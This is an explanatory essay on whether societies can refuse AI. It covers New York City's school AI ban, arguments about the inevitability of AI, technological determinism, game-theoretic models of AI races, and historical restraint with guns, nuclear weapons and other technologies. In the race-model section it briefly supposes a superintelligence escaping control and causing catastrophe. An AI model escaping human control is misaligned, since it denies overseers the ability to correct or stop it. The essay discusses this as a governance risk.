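# Can societies refuse AI, and can people keep the judgement if they do not?

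## What do refusal and human judgement mean in the debate about AI?

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) tend to propose either refusing it or preserving human judgement. Refusal means deliberately choosing not to build, deploy or use a technology despite being able to. Those who want to preserve human judgement accept that AI is here, but want people to keep making the decisions that matter, with AI as an aid. A common argument is that nobody can refuse AI any longer, so the sensible course is to keep people in charge of it.

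On September 2, 2026, New York City's public schools, the largest school system in the United States, chose refusal for younger pupils and supervision for older ones. The city banned generative AI (software that produces text, images or answers on request) for pupils up to eighth grade for one school year, with some exceptions, such as for pupils with disabilities. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high-school students may try five AI tools while a trained teacher directly supervises them. One of the tools, Quill, helps English classes with close reading and the use of evidence, for at most 15 minutes a week.

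In the transcript published by the NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave different reasons for the two halves of the policy. He said the technology industry wants people to believe that AI in early education is inevitable, and that the city disagrees. But he also said that teenagers are growing up in a world full of AI, and "we cannot pretend that that world does not exist". He rejected the idea that AI is unavoidable for young children, but relied on something close to it for teenagers. The two positions may be consistent, depending on what exactly is unavoidable and for whom.

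### The argument in four steps

Written out, the reasoning that links refusal to human judgement runs like this:

1. Powerful AI exists, or will exist.
2. No society can opt out of it.
3. So the only choice left is how to use it.
4. People should therefore keep the judgement.

O'Byrne (2025), in *Reclaiming Our Tools*, gets from step 2 to step 4 in three sentences, saying that walking away "isn't a real option anymore", that AI and digital platforms are present throughout people's lives and work, and that the real question is how to "stay human in the loop". He then advises readers to pause before adopting a new tool and to look for alternatives, both of which are small refusals. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, combines steps 2 and 3 in one sentence: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it."

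Step 1 needs little defence for today's systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Business use is less widespread. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Few of the businesses that don't use AI can have deliberately refused it, and many have probably just not got round to adopting it.

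The words "or will exist" matter because they include more powerful systems that no company has yet trained, which people could still refuse before they are built. ChatGPT already exists, so the only open questions about systems like it concern deployment and use.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. This step is a form of the inevitability claim, the claim that a technology will be built or adopted whatever anyone decides. People who argue over it are often arguing about different things.

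Amodei discussed refusal to build AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, and called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing its development "fundamentally untenable". He reasoned that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company declines to build it, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody could enforce a halt on them. He allowed only for a slight slowdown, which he thought democracies could manage if they kept advanced chips from their rivals.

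Amodei had thought a substantial slowdown was impossible, but eight months later he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace" of improvement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that developers need to slow down, but still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

The claim that stopping AI development is infeasible is also separate from the claim that it is undesirable, and step 2 needs only the first. The reasons he listed in November were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. Those are mainly reasons why development *should* not stop. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, which implies that at least one company could stop.

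His critics address different questions from his, so all three writers could be right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, because regulation shapes what markets reward, so law can favour some uses of a technology and punish others. This is a point about the industry's direction, and one could accept it while believing that somebody will build the most powerful systems regardless. Paris (2026), in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, is concerned with use, and argues that AI need not be everywhere if enough people decline to engage with it or withdraw from it.

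### Who refuses, and what

Step 2 refers to "a society" opting out but is vague about what it opts out of. The party that refuses can be one person, an institution such as a school or a company, a town, a state or the whole world. It can refuse research (finding out how to make a kind of system), building (training the system), deployment (putting it into a product, a classroom or an office, where it affects other people) or use (turning to it for a task of one's own). That makes twenty kinds of refusal, and the table illustrates each.

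| | Research | Building | Deployment | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A person** | A scientist leaves the field | An engineer turns down a job training models | A teacher keeps a chatbot out of a lesson | A student writes an essay unaided |
| **An institution** | A university closes a project | A company halts a training run | A school district switches off the AI in its software | A newspaper has its staff write without AI |
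| **A town** | A council withholds money from a local laboratory | A council turns away a data centre | A council keeps AI cameras off its streets | A town hall answers letters without AI |
| **A state** | A government forbids a kind of experiment | A government caps the size of training runs | A government bans a product from sale | A government bars its own officials from using AI |
| **The world** | A treaty closes a line of research | A treaty limits the most capable models | A treaty bans a class of AI weapons | Everyone gives AI up |

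When a state, an industry or a scientific community does the refusing, permanently or for a time, the word for it is restraint.

The first cell covers building AI, at the scale of the whole world. A more powerful system will stay unbuilt only if every group able to build it holds back. According to Anthropic, as reported by Quartz (2026), a credible slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. No such agreement exists. For this cell, step 2 is at least plausible.

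A school district deciding about deployment is in a very different position. New York committed to disabling or discontinuing the AI components of more than 38 programs it had previously allowed. If a product's AI could not be switched off, an adviser to the mayor said, New York would drop the whole product. This is enough to show, without a theory of technology, that step 2 is false in such a case.

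Most of the other cells lie somewhere between, and for each we can ask whether the refuser can act alone and whether doing so would achieve what the refuser wants. The answers differ more often than one might expect. A company can halt its own training, as OpenAI did after a security breach in 2026, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But if the aim is to keep dangerous systems out of the world, one company's pause does little while its rivals carry on. Anthropic objected to pausing alone because it would change little except who leads the field. This is presumably why people inside the companies have looked to the state for help. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools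 for slowing AI down, should that become necessary.

Refusing AI is easier in a classroom, because most of what a school wants to achieve happens there. If the aim is for nine-year-olds to learn to write a paragraph by themselves, a class in Queens loses nothing when a class in Ohio uses a chatbot, though it may lose something when its own pupils use one at home. According to El Comercio's *Es oficial, Los Ángeles prohíbe el uso de IA en escuelas*, Los Angeles blocked generative AI for its pupils in the same school year but could do so only on school devices and accounts, and even there an automatic AI summary may still appear in search results. The district could not keep its 378,000 pupils from using AI elsewhere.

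Individuals face the same problem. Some avoid AI because of its energy use, the risk to their privacy or the labour behind its training data, motives that Heilweil (2025) reviews in *Why avoiding AI is not a viable solution*. Gioino (2026) reported that Mamdani says he does not use AI himself. Yet when Mamdani announced the school policy, he described AI as present in maps, email, toasters and washing machines, so he can hardly have meant that he avoids all of it. Paris, who defends the right to refuse, concedes that users struggle to turn AI off in email and search. A person can decline to open a chatbot without anyone's permission, but avoiding every product that contains an AI model is much harder.

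Step 3 does not follow from step 2 because the cells differ. If nobody can stop AI from being built, then AI will exist, but a particular school, newsroom or town does not necessarily have to take it in. Step 3 follows for schools only if step 2 is true of schools.

In *Refusing Educational Technology*, the education researchers Shah, Stroupe and colleagues build their case on this point. They grant that the spread of generative AI through society is "virtually impossible to stop", but argue that schools need not acquiesce. They define refusal as blocking a technology's entry to protect a place and its people when one can reasonably expect it to do more harm than good. This is narrower than the definition given at the start because it requires an expectation of net harm. A school that turned down a harmless product to save money would be refusing it only in the broad sense.

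Shah and colleagues' examples also show that the line between refusing AI and supervising it can be blurred. They count a superintendent who delays a full roll-out to run a small pilot first as practising refusal. By that standard, New York's high-school pilots count as refusal, like the ban, although the city presented them as a way of preparing teenagers for AI.

### Judgement and the loop

Step 4 also has a gap. Even if the only choice left is how to use AI, one way to use it would be to hand every decision over to it, and nothing in steps 1 to 3 rules that out. Step 4 therefore needs a separate reason why people should decide.

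The reason usually given for keeping people involved is responsibility. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* treats it as a moral decision about who answers for the outcome. Pope Leo XIV makes a related case in *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, a text from his 2026 encyclical on AI, arguing that machines do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. Neither reason depends on step 2. Someone who thinks a town could do without AI may still want a person to make the decisions if the town adopts it. Step 4 could therefore hold even if step 2 is false, and it could fail even if step 2 is true, for instance if people turned out to be bad at making the decisions.

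Judgement here means deciding what matters in a particular case and answering for the decision, rather than computing an output by a given measure. When a teacher marks an essay, a program can count the spelling mistakes, but the teacher decides how much they should matter for this pupil and defends the mark to the parents.

Engineers and lawyers mostly discuss the matter as human oversight, meaning any arrangement that lets people monitor, correct or stop an AI system. They sort these arrangements by the person's position in relation to the "loop" that runs from the system's output to its effect on the world. New York's schools provide an example of each type.

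- **Human in the loop.** The output takes effect only after a person approves it. Under the city's guidance of March 2026, staff may not use an AI translation as the final draft of a critical message, as Briefly's *New guidance released on what AI can and can not do* reported, so someone has to go over the text before it reaches families.
- **Human on the loop.** The system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In the mathematics pilot a program called Edia coaches pupils step by step. It responds without waiting for the teacher to approve each hint, but the teacher is supervising and can interrupt.
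- **Human out of the loop.** The system acts and nobody approves or watches. Software that assigned pupils to classes by itself would be a case. The March guidance forbids automated decisions about academic placement, and about discipline, promotion and graduation too, according to Digital Government Hub's *NYC Public Schools Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

These terms describe a person's position and power to intervene, but not whether the person exercises any judgement. An employee who approves forty translations in ten minutes is as much in the loop as one who reads every line.

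To keep the judgement, people may have to refuse AI for some tasks. Taitt reported in *No AI until high school* that New York's teachers may use approved AI tools to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages, but not to grade work, counsel a pupil in crisis or develop a special education plan. The city chose to keep AI out of grading altogether, though it could have kept a human in the loop by letting software propose each grade for a teacher to approve.

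## Why do people say a society cannot refuse a powerful technology?

The belief that no society can opt out of a powerful technology is much older than AI. It belongs to technological determinism, a family of views holding that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Lewis Mumford described "the Machine" as something people end up serving. Jacques Ellul thought people choose their techniques, but under so much pressure to pick whatever works best that the choice is hardly theirs.

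A later generation of historians and sociologists, the social constructivists, closely studied how people had developed particular technologies and found no evidence of the Machine. People had competing ideas and reached many dead ends, and nothing had guaranteed that the bicycle would take its present shape. Scholars came to use the term "technological determinism" mostly to criticise other people's work.

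Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on this dispute and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks the constructivists dismissed too much. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that scholars who study daily decisions tend to conclude that people are in control, while those who study centuries tend to conclude the opposite. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. Someone who notices that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead has found a real pattern, and people who study ripples shouldn't dismiss it because nobody can yet explain how the Moon moves water.

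Dafoe accepts that a pattern with no known cause is open to challenge. Four mechanisms might explain why refusal fails: people can't unlearn what they know, rivals who adopt a technology overtake those who don't, systems become harder to change once established, and there are too many possible inventors for one refusal to stop a technology.

### Knowledge that nobody can unlearn

A government can close laboratories and burn manuals, but the engineers and their colleagues abroad still know how to build the technology. Even after a ban has held for many years, a single group with that knowledge and a motive can end it.

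Skills do sometimes die out, as gun-making did in Tokugawa Japan, according to Dafoe. But the bigger gap in the reasoning is that knowing how to make something isn't enough to make it. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay against the belief that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is bound to arrive, says only two companies can work at the frontier, and that they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move it slightly forward. A state can find the data centres this work needs, even though it can't erase the published papers.

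### Rivals who adopt it

Dafoe's own explanation is competition, in a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. When a new technology appears, every group is free to ignore it until one group uses it to become richer or better armed. The others must then adopt it too or lose resources to that group, which can now undersell or invade them. Opponents of determinism used to say that technology only opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

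This would explain why determinism looks more convincing in histories that cover many states over long periods. Wars are rare in the life of any one town, so a historian of the town will seldom see one force a decision. Over several centuries, nearly every state has to fight or prepare to fight. Dafoe takes an example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electricity. Britain began with local power systems, which arguably suited its politics because localities controlled them. For decades it could choose to keep them despite the extra cost. The Second World War made that cost excessive, and at about that time the country moved to a national grid.

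The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that fear of invasion hardly affects Britain's housing policy. Dafoe granted that military competition has declined a lot, but he thinks fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments.

If he's right about competition, countries should take up new technology faster when power is spread more evenly among them, because each then has more rivals able to threaten it. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured how much the number of units per head grew in each country each year. They stopped counting a technology once it was going out of date, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived didn't look backward.

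They measured how concentrated power was using each state's share of the world's total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. They then estimated how adoption varied with this concentration, controlling for war, civil war, how democratic the country was, and how close it was to heavy users of the same technology.

Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster when power was more dispersed among states. A fall in concentration of one standard deviation was associated with a rise in adoption of nearly a third, from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. This was a bigger effect than they found for war, civil war or a shift towards democracy. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The link was about 20% stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are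 of little use against an invader.

Sweden's railways show how this can work. The Swedish parliament had spent more than 25 years turning down proposals for state railway funding, and private schemes had failed. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853 and dominated the parliamentary session that opened in late November. Railway supporters now argued for railways as a matter of defence, and parliament soon agreed to pay. Swedes had known for some time that trains could move troops, so what changed was how much they worried about defence.

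This is good evidence that competition speeds adoption, but much weaker evidence that refusal is impossible. Many countries ended up using each of the twenty technologies, so the data leave out anything the world turned down. Milner and Solstad also observe that governments routinely block or delay new technology to protect the people who would lose from it. They cite an estimate that lobbying accounts for about half of the variation in how technologies spread. By their account, states hold out quite often, and tend to give in when doing so starts to look dangerous.

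### Momentum

Hughes is better known for another idea, technological momentum. While a technology is young, people can still decide what it's for and how far it should spread. Then companies invest in it, workers train for it, and other people arrange their lives around it. Eventually, changing course becomes harder than carrying on, and the technology seems beyond anyone's control. American cities are the usual example. After planners spread them out for cars, it became hard to give them dense centres that people could cross on foot.

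New York's schools faced a mild form of this problem in 2026. The city had to get AI switched off in programs it had already allowed, which was harder than refusing it at the start would have been.

Momentum implies that refusing a technology is easy early on and gets harder, so it is a better reason for deciding soon than for giving up on refusal. It can also work against a new technology, because the industries that lobby governments to keep one out are often defending an older system they have invested in.

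Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that such claims about the importance of early choices are probably overstated, and that the technologies that won out were often just more practical than the alternatives. If so, past choices constrain people less, but refusing a technology early will also do less to change which technologies they eventually use.

### Many possible inventors

If one country declines to develop a technology, another may develop it anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this idea in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that, unless research and development effectively stop, humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

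He reasons that neglected research gets easier as instruments and general understanding improve. Eventually a tiny effort is enough, or a different technology provides the same capability. Withholding money from a line of research can therefore change when the capability arrives, but not whether it does. Dafoe sees something like this in the history of AI. The idea of training neural networks by gradient descent (adjusting them in small steps to reduce their errors) came long before computers were cheap enough for it to achieve much. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, someone was likely to make the breakthrough.

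One group's refusal matters more when fewer groups could build the technology. Suppose that each of twenty groups, working independently, has a 10% chance of building some system this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If one group drops out, that chance falls only to about 86%. With two groups, the chance is 19%, and one refusal cuts it to 10%. So if *On Inevitability* is right that two companies make up the frontier, a refusal by either would matter a lot, at least until others caught up. Real groups may not be independent, though. They copy one another, and one group's refusal might persuade others to follow.

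Bostrom didn't present the conjecture as certain. It would be false if some capability stayed out of reach however long people worked on it, or if people could develop the only technology that provides a capability but never did. The conjecture also gives no date, and *On Inevitability* accuses believers in inevitable superintelligence of exploiting this kind of vagueness by arguing that because something will happen eventually, we might as well do it now. That doesn't follow, just as the fact that a person will die someday is no reason for them to die today.

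### Two states deciding whether to build

Two states deciding whether to build something dangerous face both competition and the fear of other inventors. Suppose each can either build or hold off. If both hold off, each scores 0. If only one builds, it gains 10 from its lead and the other loses 10. If both build, neither gets a lead.

Building also carries a risk of disaster that would hurt both states equally, whoever caused it, and the risk is higher when both build. The table gives one state's score for two sizes of expected loss. In the middle column, each state's expected loss is 5 if one builds and 8 if both do. In the right-hand column, these losses are 15 and 20.

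| | Losses of 5 and 8 | Losses of 15 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0 | 0 |
| This state builds, its rival holds | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| This state holds, its rival builds | −10 − 5 = −15 | −10 − 15 = −25 |
| Both build | −8 | −20 |

With losses of 5 and 8, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds, building scores 5 and holding scores 0. If the rival builds, building scores −8 and holding scores −15. Both states therefore build and score −8, although they would have scored 0 if both had held. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it's usually what people mean when they call a race unavoidable. Promises don't help, because each state does better by breaking its promise.

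With losses of 15 and 20, a state's best choice depends on what its rival does. If the rival holds, holding scores 0 and building scores −5, so holding is better. If the rival builds, holding scores −25 and building scores −20, so building is better. Both holding and both building are therefore stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma and argue that a race to superintelligence would be one.

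A state can hold off building without being certain that its rival will do the same. If it thinks the rival will hold with probability *q*, its expected payoff is −25(1 − *q*) from holding and −5*q* − 20(1 − *q*) from building. Holding is better whenever *q* is above one half. If the loss when both build were 24 instead of 20, *q* would only have to exceed one sixth. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman argue that verification can work even if it is far from perfect, as long as it keeps each side confident enough that the other is holding. But inspectors may also learn military secrets, and Katzke and Futerman cite research attributing the rarity of arms-control treaties to this problem.

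The main question is whether the real losses are closer to 5 and 8 or to 15 and 20. Katzke and Futerman point out that advocates of racing assume superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Anything that powerful would also tempt rivals to attack before it was finished, cause a catastrophe if it escaped control, and give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. This is a good objection to anyone who assumes a huge prize and small dangers, but it doesn't show that the dangers outweigh the prize.

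Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated where the line between the two kinds of game would fall. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they draw from surveys of AI researchers. Take two equally capable states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that they plot for this case. Their formulas then give three ranges:

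- Racing is the only stable outcome if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state does best to pause whatever the other does.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is less sure what it would gain by racing has less reason to risk a disaster. When the states differ in capability, there can also be a range where the leader pauses and the weaker state races to catch up.

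The model has only two states, which choose once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would leave less room for a pause. Two of these researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Governments also act on the losses they believe they face, and these beliefs can differ, so one unworried state is enough to start the race. If one government believes it faces losses of 15 and 20 while its rival believes it faces 5 and 8, the rival will build regardless, and the worried government then does best to build too.

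### Does saying it make it so?

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of recorded testimony from six hearings on AI oversight, held by a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages by theme and found three recurring assumptions: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it's inevitable, and that American companies are defending American values by building it.

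William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, told the senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company could either let society get used to AI gradually or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach objects that this left out the option of limiting the technology. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

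Leach chose representative passages and didn't count how often each assumption came up, so the study doesn't show how widely the senators shared this one. Not all the witnesses shared it, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had both signed a public call for a six-month pause. Blumenthal's remark is open to more than one reading, because Congress can do something about a shortage of law enforcers, and he was predicting, as a member of Congress, that it wouldn't.

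Critics of the inevitability claim say that predictions like his are partly self-fulfilling. *On Inevitability* describes three people who believe that superintelligence is coming anyway. An executive concludes that their own company should build it first, a security official concludes that the United States must beat China, and a safety researcher looks for ways to make it go well but never considers trying to prevent it.

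The criticism that the claim is self-fulfilling holds only if the race is a trust dilemma. With losses of 15 and 20 in the game, a state that is convinced its rival will build should build too, so convincing both states is enough to start a race that neither wanted. If the losses are 5 and 8 instead, both states would build whatever they were told.

The critics also say the claim is good for business, as New York's mayor suggested when he accused the technology industry of wanting people to believe it. A school that thinks it will have to use AI may compare products without ever considering whether to buy one. *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century* (2025), a debate piece in the journal *Global Political Economy*, describes an overwhelming sense that "there is no alternative" and sets out ways of opposing AI despite it.

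Leach also notices a tension in the industry's testimony, which presented AI as unstoppable and yet so fragile that heavy regulation would stall it. Both claims can be true if the industry's worry is that American firms would fall behind foreign ones. But then the industry is conceding that a government can slow its own companies.

None of this makes the claim false, since people often profit from saying true things. Dafoe worries about the opposite mistake, where people who think they can steer anything may put their effort into changes that competition will undo, instead of changes that would last.

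### Someone will build it, or everyone must use it

The claim that everyone must use a powerful technology is about every group in the world, not just the one most willing and able to build it, which is all that "someone will build it" refers to.

Knowledge is permanent and many people could invent a powerful technology, which supports the claim that someone will build it. Neither fact gives anyone a reason to use it, and Bostrom himself says that gaining a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it. Competition can also drive building, as in the game, but Milner and Solstad tested whether it drives adoption, and they found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention for their twenty technologies.

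Competition and momentum do influence whether people use a technology, but they affect some users much more than others. An army without railways in 1870 was in danger from armies that had them, whereas a country without cash machines would have been less convenient to live in but no more vulnerable to attack. Momentum mainly affects people who have already built their work around a technology.

Even if a company or a state is certain to build superintelligence, it does not follow that a family court must use AI. To show that the court must, someone would need to identify a rival that gains when the court goes without AI, or an AI system that the court can no longer work without.

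## Have societies ever held back a powerful technology?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, asked in his book *The Coming Wave* whether people had ever refused a technology like AI. He meant general-purpose technologies such as printing and electricity, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions. He found that some societies had delayed them. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out most of the world for almost 300 years. But he concluded that in the long run "none of it worked".

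Harrison (2023) replies in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that even if every useful technology spreads eventually, a society that keeps one out for two centuries has protected several generations from whatever harm it feared. Harrison also thinks Suleyman compared AI with the wrong technologies. Individual tinkerers developed electricity and the telephone, whereas a few very large companies build frontier AI while the United States and China compete, so nuclear weapons may be a closer match. Harrison has taken part in AI protests and spent only a few hours on each historical case, so I trust the general argument more than the conclusions about individual cases.

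### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized the best-known story of a country renouncing a powerful technology. It is about Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. Guns reached Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon copying them. According to Perrin, the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than 200 years.

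Japanese historians reject the claim that Japan gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence, much of it counts of guns in particular villages. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had 200. A decree of 1588 did order villagers to hand over their guns along with their swords, but officials cared mainly about who carried a sword in public, because that marked a warrior's rank. After a large uprising in 1637–8, one lord took 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back.

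Gun-making also survived, although Dafoe had supposed that it died out. In 1729 a gunsmith billed a single village for repairing 35 guns, seven of which needed new barrels.

The Japanese kept their guns but largely stopped using them against one another. Villagers used them to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. Each gun needed a licence, and one man lost his because his village judged him selfish. Peasants who rose up against their lords fired guns as signals but rarely at people, and the lords mostly refrained from shooting at them. Enomoto attributes this restraint partly to harsh punishments and partly to an informal understanding. A lord who broke that understanding risked his legitimacy.

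Japan also stopped improving its guns. *Guns and Government* (Morillo, 1995) compares Japan with Europe in the same period. While Japan was divided among warring lords, each had good reason to adopt new weapons and reorganise his army. After unification no lord faced a serious military rival, and the new rulers wanted stability, so the development of weapons nearly stopped for about 250 years. European states never united in this way, and they kept fighting and developing new weapons. Morillo criticises Perrin for leaving out this political background.

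The pause ended in the nineteenth century, when Western powers threatened Japan and reformers began importing European guns. Dafoe's theory of military competition would predict this. Japan could neglect its weapons while it had no rivals to fear, so it is a poor precedent for countries that have rivals.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a better example, because states gave them up while their rivals were still armed. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* presents the bomb as a counterexample to the common assumption that powerful technologies spread widely. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. States abandoned most of them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so about three in four of these programmes left no arsenal.

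Sweden pursued nuclear weapons from the 1940s and could have built one by the late 1950s, but formally gave up the effort in 1968. Harrison lists several reasons: a small arsenal might have drawn Sweden into a war without deterring anyone, the ruling Social Democrats wanted the money for the welfare state, the public had turned against the idea during the 1960s, and going ahead could have split the party. Sweden has never reversed the decision.

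Kazakhstan inherited a large nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, hesitated to disarm because he feared Russia, but the country gave up its weapons in 1995 with American money and technical help. A protest movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov had already made the authorities cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. Unlike Sweden, South Africa built its own bombs, and then dismantled them.

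The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 can't explain all of this. It had no effective verification in its early years, and Asterisk names six countries that stayed out while running weapons programmes: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. India, Israel and Pakistan have the bomb today. North Korea joined the treaty, left it and built one too.

Some of the abandoned bomb programmes were also failures. More recent programmes have generally fared worse than the early ones, even though most of the original scientific secrets are now public. A government that can't build a working bomb hasn't really refused one. Sweden is a stronger example of refusal because it had the ability to build one.

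Sweden and many other states have declined for decades to build nuclear weapons, although a few others have them.

### Three technologies that people were slow to use

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases where someone stood to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to other people. It calls these cases "resisted technological temptations". In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger described three of them and estimated what was lost by each refusal.

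The largest estimate is for solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (March 2023), Heninger put the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, mostly from avoided climate damage. A large country that paid the entire direct cost might still have a net gain of around $10 billion a year. No country had tried it by then.

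Climate scientists were the first to hold back on geoengineering. The subject was taboo until 2006, and only one or two papers on it appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

Outdoor experiments have remained off limits for longer. British researchers cancelled one called SPICE in 2012, after a public outcry and a dispute over a patent. A Harvard team planned a test flight in northern Sweden that would have released no particles, but shelved it after environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected. Harrison thinks the protests mattered more in the Harvard case than in the British one. Large countries seem unwilling to go ahead without experiments that measure the risks, and opponents block the experiments partly because nobody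 has shown that they are safe.

#### Nuclear power

France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, while several of its neighbours have turned against it. Italians voted against it in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government called this a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion and planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident in Japan. According to Coda Story, Giorgia Meloni's government is trying again, arguing that the technology, the climate and geopolitics have all changed. Even if it succeeds, Italy will have gone without nuclear power for well over 30 years.

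Germany decided after Fukushima to close its nuclear plants and scheduled the last closures for April 2023. In the nuclear study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion a year.

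Sweden's refusal was less effective. The country voted in a 1980 referendum to phase out nuclear energy gradually, as the Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* recounts, but decades later it still got over 40% of its electricity from nuclear power.

The United States never voted to stop building nuclear plants, but its regulator kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and builders almost stopped starting new ones. Heninger isn't sure whether opponents of nuclear power intended this or whether the regulator just had no reason to care about cost, in which case it wasn't a refusal.

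His estimate of the American loss assumes that a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, could move from coal to nuclear power, and that under better regulation nuclear power would be $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour. The switch would then save $16 billion a year. Coal also causes about 25 deaths for every million megawatt-hours, mainly through air pollution, so the switch would prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. Replacing natural gas instead would prevent only about 2,000 and save hardly any money on the electricity itself. The $20 figure is the weakest part of the calculation, since it partly depends on Americans learning to build reactors as cheaply as South Koreans do.

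Limiting deployment also slowed the technology's development. Rick Korzekwa, who drew lessons from the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, notes that nuclear plants were getting cheaper until about 1970 as companies built more of them. Engineers then had fewer plants to learn from, so they made slower progress on cost and safety, and the high cost became another reason not to build.

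#### Human challenge trials

A vaccine trial normally takes months because researchers must wait for some of the volunteers to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, researchers infect the volunteers on purpose, which is faster and needs fewer people. Societies held back this research method, but only partially. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes challenge trials as indispensable in developing a recent malaria vaccine.

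Ethics boards have reviewed such trials in the United States since 1974, when Congress responded to a series of scandals, including one in which doctors had given hepatitis to mentally disabled children. A board can expect public disgrace if it approves a harmful study but gets little credit for approving a useful one, so it has a strong incentive to be cautious.

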